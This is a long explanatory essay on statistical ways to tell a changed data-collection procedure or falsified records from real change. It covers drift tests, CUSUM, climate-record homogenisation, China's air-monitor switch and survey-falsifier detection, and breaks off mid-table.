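The program compares an old batch of rows with a new one by adding the average similarity within each batch and subtracting twice the average similarity between them. If both batches come from the same process, rows are about as similar across batches as within them, so the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.62 within the batches and 0.58 between them, the result is 0.06. To find out whether 0.06 is large, the program pools all the rows, splits them at random into two new batches, recalculates the result, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If only three of the thousand random splits give 0.06 or more, the p-value is about 0.3 per cent.

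An auditor can also train a classifier on half of each batch to tell the batches apart, then test it on the remaining rows. If 1,000 rows remain, 500 from each batch, random guessing would get about 500 right, and would get 560 or more right less than once in 10,000 tries. The auditor can then read the rows that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, which often hint at what changed.

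Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros used this idea in 2011 to show that well-known image collections had recognisable characteristics. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated their "Name That Dataset" experiment with modern neural networks and found that the networks learned general patterns in each collection, rather than just memorising individual pictures.

### Which tests worked in trials

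Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects such as cars and birds. They changed the data in ways such as adding noise, rotating pictures and removing members of one class, and they varied the strength of the changes and the share of the data affected. The table gives the share of these changes that each method detected.

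| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the output scores of an existing model | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on every raw pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the batches apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was to run the new images through a model already trained to recognise the objects and test each of its output scores for a change from the old data. A developer who trained an earlier model on the old data can do this with little extra work. Training a new classifier to separate the batches worked poorly with 100 images or fewer, presumably because that was too little training data.

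These averages depend on the changes that Rabanser and colleagues chose to simulate. When a change affected a tenth of the images, the best method found it 25 per cent of the time with 100 images and 66 per cent with 10,000. It found faint noise only 10 per cent of the time, even with 10,000 images. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that they did not design the method to resist an adversary, who could alter the images in ways that leave the model's outputs unchanged.

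The tests also found an unplanned difference in the standard version of the handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The difference did not harm the model.

In October 2026, Pullu and colleagues reproduced the earlier detection rates to within about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then constructed a label for each row of a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol and changed some of the labels in known places. When they changed between 5 and 10 per cent of all labels, a fast version of MMD flagged 80 per cent of the affected blocks and 3 per cent of the clean ones. They had set the alarm threshold using some of the same clean blocks, so the true false-alarm rate may be higher. When they changed 0.6 per cent or less, no test reliably separated affected blocks from clean ones,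 even though 0.57 per cent of this table is about 780,000 labels.

Testing each field separately also failed, because it flagged every block in the Trendyol table. Some columns held something like identification numbers, which differ between any two stretches of a table. The running numbers in the factory's signed records would cause the same problem, since every number in April is higher than every number in March. An auditor should leave such fields out of the comparison and check them separately for gaps.

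Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested open-source detection tools by replacing one collection of aerial photographs with another that had similar classes. One model's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent after the switch. Most tests needed windows of 32 or 64 images to detect it reliably, though one did well with 16. The published score is the share of shifted windows that a test flagged, so a test that flagged every window would score 100 per cent. Methods that judged one image at a time did badly. When set to recognise 95 per cent of the images from one source, they misjudged 83 to 88 per cent of those from the other.

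The test in *AutoSciDACT* (2025) found a clear difference between the object images that Rabanser and colleagues used and a careful replication of them by the team that repeated the ImageNet procedure. The difference between the original images and synthetic ones from a generative model was much smaller. A supplier who fabricates records with a good generative model might therefore pass a two-sample test more easily than one who honestly collects new records.

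### A running total for a continuous stream

Comparing whole months means waiting for the month to end. For a steady stream of readings, engineers have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here z_t is the distance of reading t from its normal value, in standard deviations (a measure of usual spread). To catch a fall, the auditor counts readings below normal as positive. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The floor at zero stops a long run of high readings from pushing the total far below zero, which would delay detection of a later fall. Bourazas (2026), in the lecture *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the auditor most wants to catch.

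Suppose the factory's daily average is normally 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and someone lowers the coefficient on day 4, which reduces the true mean of the record to 50. The shift is one standard deviation, so the auditor sets k to half the shift, 0.5, and chooses h = 5.

| Day | Daily average | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 53 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 64 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 49 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
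| 5 | 52 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 43 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 55 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 47 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 50 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 44 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 51 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 46 | 1.4 | 5.8 (alarm) |

No day looks alarming by itself, since even the lowest average, 43, is less than two standard deviations below normal. But the sum crosses 5 on the ninth day after the change. The changepoint, the time at which the behaviour of the series changed, is usually estimated as the day after the sum was last zero, which here is day 4.

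Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of readings before an alarm, where b = h + 1.166:

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k²

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives a false alarm about every 940 days. To find the time to detection, the auditor replaces k with k minus the size of the shift, which gives about 10 days for a shift of one standard deviation. At one false alarm every 940 days per factory, a regulator who watches 300 factories would get one about every three days. Running a second sum to catch rises would double the rate of false alarms.

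Smaller cheats take much longer to find. If a manager lowers readings by about 4 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent calibration tolerance in the regulator's agreement, the average shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation. With the same settings, this shift takes about 140 days to detect. Setting k to 0.1 and h to 14.8 would shorten this to about 84 days with roughly the same rate of false alarms, but the larger drop to 50 would then take 17 days to find instead of 10.

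The auditor also has to keep the normal value fixed. If a manager lowers the coefficient by 1 per cent a month and the auditor recalculates "normal" from each previous month, the sum will hardly ever rise.

All these times apply to independent readings. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 when each reading keeps half of the previous reading's deviation. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the earlier ones and monitor the difference between the reading and the prediction, called the residual.

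### How many records a test needs

Suppose inspectors normally label 10 per cent of factories "not working", and the auditor wants to notice if a change of instructions raises this to 11 per cent. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of records needed in each batch is about

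n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.11, the sum in square brackets is 0.1879, so n = 7.84 × 0.1879 / 0.0001, or about 14,700 labels before the change and the same number after it.

If the regulator gets one label a month from each of 300 factories, collecting 14,700 takes about four years. If the auditor compared one month with the next, the share would have to jump from 10 to about 18 per cent for the auditor to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. Smaller changes need many more labels because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent takes about 3,800 labels in each batch, and detecting a rise to 10.5 per cent takes about 58,000.

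Even these numbers are too low if a few people do all the labelling. Labels by the same inspector tend to resemble each other, so 50 labels from one person carry less information than one label each from 50 people. Survey researchers correct for this by multiplying the required sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 labels per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, which raises 14,700 to about 51,000.

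Developers of large models often have so much data that their tests flag differences too small to justify retraining. With ten million records in each batch, a rise from 10 per cent to 10.04 per cent is enough to trigger an alarm most of the time. It therefore helps to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to report the size of each difference beside its p-value.

### Testing hundreds of fields

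A test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate flags one unchanged field in twenty. An auditor who tests 200 unchanged fields should expect ten alarms, and the chance of getting none is below one in 10,000 if the fields are independent. An auditor who repeats this every day for a year will run 73,000 tests and get about 3,650 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 fields, the auditor raises an alarm only when a p-value is below 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 per cent, however the fields are related. But the correction also makes real changes harder to detect. Detecting the rise from 10 to 11 per cent would now take about 38,000 records in each batch instead of 14,700.

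A less strict method, published by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged fields. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00025, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that field and every field before it. Suppose the smallest five p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0009 and 0.004. The first four are below their thresholds of 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001. If the fifth and all later ones are above theirs, the auditor flags four fields, while Bonferroni would flag only the first. The method can fail when the fields depend on each other in unusual ways.

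The right correction depends on how much work each alarm creates. I expect most regulators to prefer Bonferroni if they have to send someone to a factory each time. The less strict method finds more, so it makes sense when checking an alarm takes ten minutes with a spreadsheet. With either method, one cause can trigger alarms in many fields at once. A new coefficient changes the hourly reading, the daily average and the monthly total, and the auditor should count those changes as a single event.

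### What an alarm leaves open

When the factory's average falls from 60 to 50, any of these tests can show that the fall is larger than chance would explain. But none of them can distinguish a lowered coefficient from a uniformly cleaner process, because both would produce the same April file.

The tests can still narrow the search. The cumulative sum gives a likely date for the change, so the auditor can look for a change notice, a service visit or new treatment equipment around then. A classifier picks out the rows that differ most, and those would lead the auditor quickly to the missing start-up hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label those rows correctly and checking whether the existing model gets them right, as a rough guide to whether the change is harmful. That check would be less useful for the lowered coefficient, because the labeler would first need to know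 the true concentration.

The researchers who studied the ImageNet replication had the written procedure and the raw ratings, and nobody was trying to deceive them, but they still disagree about what caused the last few points of lost accuracy. A regulator with two files and a suspicious drop is in a worse position, and would probably learn more from measuring at the chimney with a portable analyser for a week than from running another test on the same numbers.

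## How can a changed procedure be told from a change in the world?

A regulator can use a portable analyser to measure what is in the chimney this week, but not what was in it in March. To explain a fall that has already happened, the auditor needs a second source that was recording at the time. Climatologists face the same problem when they estimate how much the air has warmed since 1900, because weather services have since moved their stations, replaced the thermometers and changed the hours at which people read them.

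An auditor can tell a changed procedure from a change in the world by subtracting the readings of a reference source, which measures the same thing independently, from the suspect readings. Events in the world affect both sources and cancel out, while a change in how one of them was collected remains. This works only if the same events affect the reference and it did not undergo the same change of procedure.

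The errors that climatologists want to remove from temperature records are large compared with global warming, which has been about 1°C. Lindau and Venema (2018), in *The joint influence of break and noise variance on the break detection*, subtracted one station's temperatures from the other's in 316 pairs of neighbouring German stations. Neighbours have nearly the same climate, so the difference should show hardly any trend. The typical trend was 0.63°C per century, which implies an error of roughly 0.4°C per century in a single station's record.

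### An example with three stations

Suppose the regulator also runs three air-quality stations in the factory's town, one at a school, one at the factory gate and one at a hospital. In May, somebody changes a setting at the gate station that lowers its nitrogen dioxide readings by 6 micrograms per cubic metre. The numbers are invented.

| Month | School | Gate | Hospital | Gate − School | Gate − Hospital | School − Hospital |
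|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 51 | 55 | 46 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| February | 44 | 48 | 41 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| March | 47 | 54 | 43 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| April | 42 | 47 | 38 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| May | 37 | 35 | 34 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| June | 30 | 31 | 27 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| July | 34 | 32 | 28 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| August | 35 | 34 | 31 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Change in the four-month average | −12 | −18 | −12 | −6 | −6 | 0 |

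Readings at all three stations fall from winter to summer, so the gate station's record doesn't look odd on its own. The two differences that include the gate both drop by 6 in May, while the difference between the school and the hospital stays the same, so the change happened at the gate. With only two stations, the auditor would know that one of them had changed but not which.

The change may still be real. If a bus company closed its depot beside the gate in May, the air there would become cleaner, but readings at the other two stations would hardly change. Climatologists presume that a lasting change at one station is artificial because the weather rarely changes permanently in one field and not in the next, but pollution often does. The auditor therefore has to consider what each possible reference has in common with the suspect station.

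| What happened | Gate minus a neighbouring station | Gate minus a second instrument beside it |
|---|---|---|
| The weather changed across the town | No change | No change |
| Somebody altered the gate station's setting | Step | Step |
| The bus depot closed | Step | No change |
| The regulator updated all its stations in the same hour | No change | Step, if the second instrument kept the old software |

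A neighbouring factory is a poor reference for the chimney's readings. It has its own furnace and treatment equipment, even if it burns the same fuel, and a real improvement at either factory would change the difference between their readings. A second analyser on the same chimney is much better. For labels, the equivalent is to have two inspectors label some of the same factories on the same day.

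### Why subtracting can reduce the noise

Subtraction has a cost, because the difference contains the random fluctuations of both stations. Whether it ends up noisier than the original depends on how closely the two stations fluctuate together. If both have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) and their correlation is ρ, then

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

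At a correlation of one half, this equals σ², so subtracting neither helps nor hurts. At 0.9, the variance falls to a fifth of the original, and the auditor needs about a fifth as many months to detect a step of the same size. At 0.3, the variance rises by 40 per cent, which makes small steps harder to find. Subtracting might still be worthwhile, since it removes changes in the weather that would otherwise look like changes in procedure.

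Temperature is a favourable case because readings from nearby stations are usually strongly correlated. Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, found that among the 100 nearest neighbours of each US station, more than 99.5 per cent had a correlation with it above 0.5, and 90 per cent had a correlation of at least 0.8.

### The pairwise algorithm

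Menne and Williams worked at the US National Climatic Data Center and wrote a program that applies the three-station reasoning to thousands of stations, each of which may have changed several times. It has six steps:

1. **Choose neighbours and subtract.** For each station, the program takes the 100 nearest others and ranks them by how closely their month-to-month changes match. (An old step then spoils one value instead of every value after it.) It keeps about 40, chosen so that at least seven report in every month where possible, and subtracts each one from the station.
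2. **Find the shifts.** In each difference series, the program tries every possible date and compares the average before with the average after. It splits the series where the gap is most significant, then searches each part in the same way, and checks whether earlier splits are still needed.
3. **Check the form.** Around each shift, it fits a flat line, a slope, a step, a step on a slope, and a step where the slope also changes. If a plain slope fits best, it deletes the shift.
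4. **Find the station responsible.** Each shift counts once against both stations in the pair. The program assigns the shift to the station and date with the highest count, removes the matching counts from its neighbours, and repeats until no count exceeds one.
5. **Settle the date.** Different pairs give slightly different dates for the same event, especially when the step is small. If the station's history lists a move or a new instrument within the range of uncertainty, the program uses that date. Otherwise it takes the most common one.
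6. **Estimate the size.** The program measures the step against every neighbour that has no shift of its own for 24 months on either side. It needs at least three such estimates, takes the median, and corrects the record only if the estimates clearly agree on the direction.

In the three-station example, the gate has a count of two in May and the others have one each. Once the program assigns the shift to the gate, the other counts fall to zero. The program would find the step of −6 but would not correct it, because two neighbours are too few.

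To choose between the five shapes, the program uses a score that weighs the fit against the complexity:

score = n × log(SSE/n) + p × log(n)

Here n is the number of months, SSE is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the fitted shape, and p is the number of parameters, which ranges from one for a flat line to five for a step with two slopes. The best shape is the one with the lowest score. Without the second term, the most complicated shape would always score lowest because it can bend to fit the noise.

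At Chula Vista, California, the program found two significant steps in the record of maximum temperatures. Both matched station moves recorded in the written history, on 1 January 1982 and 25 April 1985.

The record from Cheesman, Colorado, was much harder. Compared with its neighbours, the station drifted by more than 4°C in five years, jumped back, and drifted again. The program removed the jumps but kept the drift, which made the corrected record absurd. Menne and Williams inspected the corrected US records by eye and judged 15 to 20 per cent of them physically unrealistic, so they changed the program to correct every shift as a simple step.

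### How much it finds

Menne and Williams tested the program on 1,000 simulated groups of 21 stations, each with 100 years of monthly values and five steps on average. About two thirds of the steps were no larger than one standard deviation of the monthly values. The program found 67 per cent of the steps, and most of those it missed were smaller than half a standard deviation. Of the steps it reported, 6.8 per cent were false, and this rose to 19.7 per cent when the simulation also included gradual changes at single stations.

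The more traditional method averages the neighbours into one reference series and attributes every shift to the station under test. In one simulation, that station had no steps, but each of its five neighbours had two. The pairwise program correctly attributed no steps to the station 95 per cent of the time. The averaging method never did, because the neighbours' ten steps had been mixed into the reference and it attributed them to the station.

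When the neighbours were sound and the station had two steps, averaging found 55 per cent of the steps and the pairwise program found 44 per cent. However, 21 per cent of averaging's reports were false, compared with 5.6 per cent of the pairwise program's. Menne and Williams found that the pairwise program does as well as averaging once it has about seven neighbours. An auditor who compares one supplier with the average of the others should keep the first simulation in mind, since the others may have changed their procedures too.

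The inventors ran these tests themselves, but a European project called HOME ran a blind one, which Venema, Mestre and colleagues (2012) describe in *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data*. Victor Venema generated artificial climate records, added an average of five steps per station per century, and published them. Participants returned 25 sets of corrected data before he revealed where the steps were. The table shows some results for 111 temperature stations.

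| Method | Steps found | Sound years wrongly flagged | Remaining error in a station's trend (°C per century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 1.19 |
| Pairwise algorithm, run by its inventors | 34% | under 0.5% | 0.69 |
| PRODIGE, which compares pairs and has a person combine the results | 35% | 2% | 0.33 |
| ACMANT, which uses an averaged reference | 50% | 3% | 0.63 |
| A test of each station on its own | 21% | 1% | 2.52 |

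The last row is the best evidence for using a reference. The program that didn't use one wrongly flagged few years, but its corrections more than doubled the error in the trends, presumably because they removed real changes in the simulated climate.

The pairwise algorithm found only half as large a share of the steps as in its inventors' simulations, probably in part because the HOME networks had between seven and eight stations on average, which left most stations with fewer neighbours than the algorithm needs. The share of steps found is also a poor measure of how well an algorithm corrects the data. PRODIGE found almost the same share as the pairwise algorithm but left half as much error in the trends. A regulator who wants to correct the March readings and keep them should test separately whether the correction is the right size.

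The results also depend on who runs the correction program. The developers of one such program, MASH, cut the monthly errors by 37 per cent, but a first-time user who ran it on some of the same networks made the errors 9 per cent larger than in the uncorrected data.

### Why a known date helps

The factory's agreement requires change notices, which make the effect of a change much easier to detect because the auditor knows the date and needs only one comparison. Without a notice, a program has to try every date and pick the largest gap. The largest of a hundred random gaps is usually much bigger than a single random gap, so the threshold has to be higher to avoid false alarms.

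The test in the pairwise algorithm, the standard normal homogeneity test, computes for each possible date c

T = c × a² + (n − c) × b²

where a and b are the averages before and after that date, after the program has rescaled the series to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one date fixed in advance, chance alone gives T above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time. For the largest T in a series of 100 values, the threshold is about 9.2. A step of half a standard deviation in the middle of the series typically gives a T of about 6. The auditor can therefore usually confirm it with a change notice and usually misses it without one.

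Menne and Williams use both kinds of evidence. Their program first searches with the higher threshold, then adds the documented events, whose effects may have been too small for the search to find.

A dishonest manager at the supplier can exploit this by lowering the coefficient on the day of a scheduled service. The step then falls on a documented date, so the auditor may attribute it to the service. The settings recorded before and after the service, together with a test-gas reading taken at each point, would show whether the service accounts for the whole step.

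### When the noise is too large

Above some level of noise in the difference, the dates a search finds mean almost nothing. Lindau and Venema located this level by simulating series of 100 values, each with seven steps at random dates, at different signal-to-noise ratios (here, the spread of the step signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise). They scored the steps that a standard search found against the true ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than leaving the data alone.

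At a ratio of one half, the search had an error of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for seven dates chosen at random. The search's error fell to 0.21 at a ratio of 1 and to 0.05 at a ratio of 2.

Random dates do surprisingly well because a series with seven steps has long stretches at different levels, and even badly placed cuts separate some of the high stretches from the low ones. Lindau and Venema show that if a series has m true steps and someone cuts it at k random dates, the cuts explain on average

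k / (m + k)

of the variance that the steps cause. With seven of each, that is half.

The search picks the dates that explain the most total variance, including noise. Suppose the steps have a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 4, a ratio of one half in standard deviations. The true dates explain all of the step variance and, by luck, about 7 per cent of the noise, for a total of 1.28. Dates chosen to fit the noise explain about 31 per cent of it and half of the step variance, for a total of 1.73, so the search picks the wrong dates. If the noise variance is only 0.25, the true dates explain about 1.02 and the wrong ones about 0.58, so the search picks the true dates.

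The false solution often passes the significance test too, because the series contains real steps and the cuts capture some of them. The auditor would correctly conclude that the procedure had changed, but would then look for a service visit in the wrong month. When Lindau and Venema made the test stricter by half, the average error rose to 0.82 because the search missed more of the real steps.

Increasing the number of values to 1,200, with the ratio still at one half, cut the error from 0.72 to 0.10. Averaging monthly values into yearly ones helps little, because it multiplies the ratio by about 3.4 but leaves a twelfth as many values, and the two effects nearly cancel. An auditor with hourly readings has thousands of values a year, although they are not independent.

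To estimate the ratio before searching, the auditor can cut the difference series at random dates and measure how the explained variance grows with the number of cuts. Noise makes it grow slowly and steadily, while real steps make it rise quickly and then level off. This method gave an average ratio of about one half for monthly temperatures across 443 pairs of German stations. The HOME records had an average of 1.18, so the blind test was probably easier than real German data would have been.

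Lindau and Venema tested a method that searches for many steps at once. They cite other work in which methods that search for one step at a time worked better on noisy data.

### A change everywhere at once

If the regulator installs new software at the school, the gate and the hospital in the same hour, and the software lowers every reading by 6, the differences between the three stations stay the same. The town's air appears to have improved. Menne and Williams state that comparing stations cannot work when every station changes on the same date.

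Real networks seldom change so neatly. In the middle and late 1980s, the US weather service replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones at about two thirds of the stations in its volunteer network. The replacements took several years, and the remaining third kept their old thermometers, so analysts could usually compare a station that had switched with nearby stations that had not.

Partial changes still bias the data. *Benchmarking monthly homogenization algorithms* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, cites a bias of half a degree in the Alpine temperature trend between the 1870s and the 1980s. Changes in the hours of observation and a gradual shift of the network towards less urban sites caused it. Early Alpine rain gauges also stood higher above the ground, which lowered recorded rainfall by about 10 per cent. In the HOME test, 30 per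 cent of the networks had a group of stations that changed together. The pairwise algorithm reduced the trend error of single stations by 42 per cent, but that of whole-network averages by only 8 per cent. PRODIGE halved the error of the averages, so a shared change can sometimes be corrected.

The old remedy is to run both procedures side by side for a while. In the 1850s, the meteorologist Karl Kreil used several years of round-the-clock measurements to correct for changes in observing hours. The regulator could leave the old software on a few stations for three months, or update a third of the stations each month. If it rewrites the labelling instructions for all inspectors, it could have them label some factories under both versions. EPA's correction of its particle monitors affected many stations at once, but the agency had reference samplers beside some of the monitors, and those samplers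 did not receive the update.

This overlap has to be in place before the change. Afterwards, the only option left is an outside source that nobody in the network controls.

### China's automatic monitors

The best-known use of such a source concerns Chinese air pollution. Local officials used to report readings from stations they ran themselves, and their superiors judged them partly on the results. There were already reasons to doubt these readings. Dialogue Earth pointed out that Beijing's official figure for PM10, all particles below 10 micrometres, was often lower than the nearby US embassy's figure for PM2.5, even though PM10 includes these finer particles.

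China then switched its stations to automatic monitors that sent readings directly to the central government. Greenstone, He and colleagues used the switch to measure how much the old reports had understated pollution, in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022). They collected news reports to find the exact switch date for 654 stations in 123 cities (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). They then compared reported PM10 just before and just after each date (regression discontinuity). Pollution changes with the season and the economy, but there is no reason for it to jump on the day a city connects a new monitor. The dates also differed between cities, so a single national event could not explain all the jumps.

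Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Separate estimates for each city showed a rise in more than 70 per cent of them, and in 33 cities the rise was too large to attribute to chance.

Dirtier air could also explain the jump. The University of Chicago, which puts the jump at 37 per cent, reports that satellite measurements showed no change in true air quality at the switch. City officials could not edit the satellite data, but the data are only a rough reference. Satellites measure how much light the particles block through the whole depth of the atmosphere, and Dialogue Earth gave an uncertainty of about 25 per cent for its own satellite estimates of PM2.5 in China. That uncertainty would seriously weaken a study of one city on one day, but it matters less here because many of the errors are the same before and after the switch, and others average out over 123 cities.

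The change of instruments is harder to rule out. An automatic monitor and a manual sampler can give different readings of the same air even if everyone is honest, as EPA found with its own monitors. The satellite data show only that the air stayed the same, which fits both falsified old reports and a new monitor that reads high. The variation between cities is some evidence for falsification, because a difference between instruments should have raised readings by a similar proportion everywhere. But cities may have had different old equipment or different kinds of dust. To separate the two explanations completely, someone would have had to run both instruments side by side at stations where officials could not alter the manual readings.

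The switch also changed actual pollution levels over the following years. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that used satellite estimates from 2008 to 2017 and found that automation reduced pollution most near the monitors, with the effect fading to nothing beyond about 120 kilometres. Apparently, officials who could no longer adjust the numbers cleaned up the air where the government measured it. An auditor who compared averages from the five years before and after the switch would therefore mix the change in reporting with the real drop in pollution that followed, so the comparison has to stay close to the date of the switch.

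Even if nobody had lied, a model trained on these records would learn that pollution rose by a third on a date when the air had not changed.

### Is an abrupt change more suspicious?

The NSA guidance's rule of thumb is that an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack than drift, on the assumption that people who compromise a system often want quick, large effects. Some of the Chinese factories fit this pattern, since changing a coefficient lowers the readings at once.

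But innocent changes can be abrupt too, as with EPA's firmware update or the switch from miles to kilometres, which the guidance itself gives as an example of drift. They are also common. According to Variable Variability, Victor Venema's blog, a temperature record typically has about one step every 15 to 20 years, so a network of 300 stations would have 15 to 20 innocent steps a year. If three stations a year were also tampered with, all abruptly, about six out of seven steps would still be innocent. Chimney analysers probably have more innocent steps, because they need far more servicing than thermometers.

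In China, the rule would have led an auditor to suspect the accurate monitors. If local officials had understated pollution for years, the abrupt change in the data came when the false reporting stopped.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change was abrupt. In one of Menne and Williams's tests, their program classified about 45 per cent of the comparisons containing a step of half a standard deviation as gradual trends. Trends lasting up to about two years were also almost indistinguishable from steps. A manager who lowers the coefficient by 1 per cent a month needs 18 months to bring it from 60 to 50, so this manipulation could look like a step or a trend.

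Comparing readings with a reference helps to detect both sudden and gradual changes. If the factory's analyser reads further and further below a second analyser on the same chimney, something is wrong with one of them. The auditor has to keep the starting period fixed, as with the cumulative sum. A change notice helps to explain a sudden gap, and a test-gas reading can show whether a gradual one comes from an ageing sensor. If the sensor passes and the gap remains, the auditor should check the coefficient and the sampling tube.

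## How can auditors check whether people followed the procedure?

When an inspector from the contracted firm labels a factory's treatment equipment "working", the auditor can either inspect the equipment again or look for evidence that the inspector went there. Auditors have no direct test for inspectors like the test gas they use to check sensors. Survey researchers have the same problem with interviewers, and organisers of medical trials have it with hospitals. Both groups have caught enough cheats to test their methods on real cases.

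### Repeating a random sample

The most direct check is to collect some of the records a second time. Suppose a share p of the labels breaks the rules. A label picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p, so n random labels are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad label, the auditor sets that probability to 5 per cent and solves for n:

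n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of labels that break the rules | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To be fairly confident of finding at least one bad label, an auditor needs about 3/p checks, where p is the share of labels that are bad. If that share is 1 per cent, 299 checks are enough for thirty thousand labels or thirty million. A small batch needs fewer, so if exactly 3 of a month's 300 labels are bad, 189 checks will do. If all 299 checks come out clean, the auditor can be fairly confident that the share of bad labels is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero.

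The formula assumes that the sample is random. If the auditor revisits only factories near the office, the results describe only those factories. The formula also assumes that the inspector cannot predict the sample, so the auditor should again draw it only after receiving the data.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the auditor will recognise a bad label. If a check exposes only half of the bad labels it examines, finding a 1 per cent share takes 598 checks instead of 299. A correct label may also look wrong because equipment has broken down since the first visit, and honest inspectors sometimes disagree. If they disagree about 8 per cent of factories, 299 revisits will produce about 24 disagreements even if nobody cheated. It is often easier to check whether the visit took place, by asking the guard at the gate or comparing the serial number on the form with the one on the machine.

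Survey firms do much the same when they call respondents back. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, note that repeat interviews are expensive and that respondents who misremember the first interview can make an honest interviewer look suspicious.

The formula treats all records alike, but cheating is usually concentrated in a few people. An auditor who mainly suspects individual collectors should therefore check some records from each of them. Schwanhäuser's team studied a German survey of refugees in which 98 interviewers recorded 4,816 interviews with individual adults. One interviewer had invented all 289 of hers, and 49 random checks would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Another falsifier had only 16 interviews. Even if all 16 had been fake, finding one with the same probability would have taken about 820 random checks. Checking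 five interviews from each interviewer would have taken at most 490 checks, and would have caught somebody who invented half of their interviews about 97 per cent of the time.

### Traces of the work

Auditors can check records created during the work, which the worker may not think to fake. Besides the arrival times and original labels that the agreement requires, a tablet can log its location, how long each question took and who changed an answer. *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer et al., 2016) describes survey firms that time each section of an interview, record sound at random moments and track the interviewer's location.

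Suppose an inspector files twelve labels between 16:00 and 16:25 for factories 20 kilometres apart. The inspector may have stayed at the hotel, or may have visited the factories and taken notes on paper because there was no phone signal. Auditors can usually tell which from the location log. They can also use the edit history to find changes made by someone other than the inspector, such as a supervisor who changed thirty labels from "not working" to "working" the night before the deadline.

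If two inspectors label some of the same factories, the auditor can measure how well they agree. The raw percentage is misleading. Suppose that a careful inspector and a lazy one each label 20 of 100 factories "not working", and the lazy one picks the 20 at random. They will agree on about 68 factories by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

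The lazy inspector scores about 0. Two careful inspectors who agree on 92 of 100 factories score (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.75. Perfect agreement between people who are supposed to work separately is also a warning sign, because one may be copying the other.

### Three known falsifiers

Interviewers who invent interviews to save effort tend to make similar choices. They finish quickly, choose answers that skip the follow-up questions, pick the middle of rating scales and avoid questions that need a written answer. They also try not to attract attention, so they leave few multiple-choice questions blank and rate the interview very favourably. They tend to make up more exact incomes than real respondents report, who often round to the nearest hundred.

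Schwanhäuser and colleagues turned such habits into 32 indicators and tested them on the refugee survey, which ran in 2016. The survey firm's routine checks had exposed the first falsifier, and a later investigation confirmed two more, who had started inventing interviews only in the second half of the fieldwork. For every interviewer and indicator, the researchers computed

z = (interviewer's value − average of all interviewers) / standard deviation

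with the sign arranged so that a positive number is suspicious. They added up the 32 values and flagged anyone whose total was far above the average. They also tried cluster analysis, which sorts interviewers into groups with similar values.

| Method | Falsifiers found | Honest interviewers flagged |
|---|---|---|
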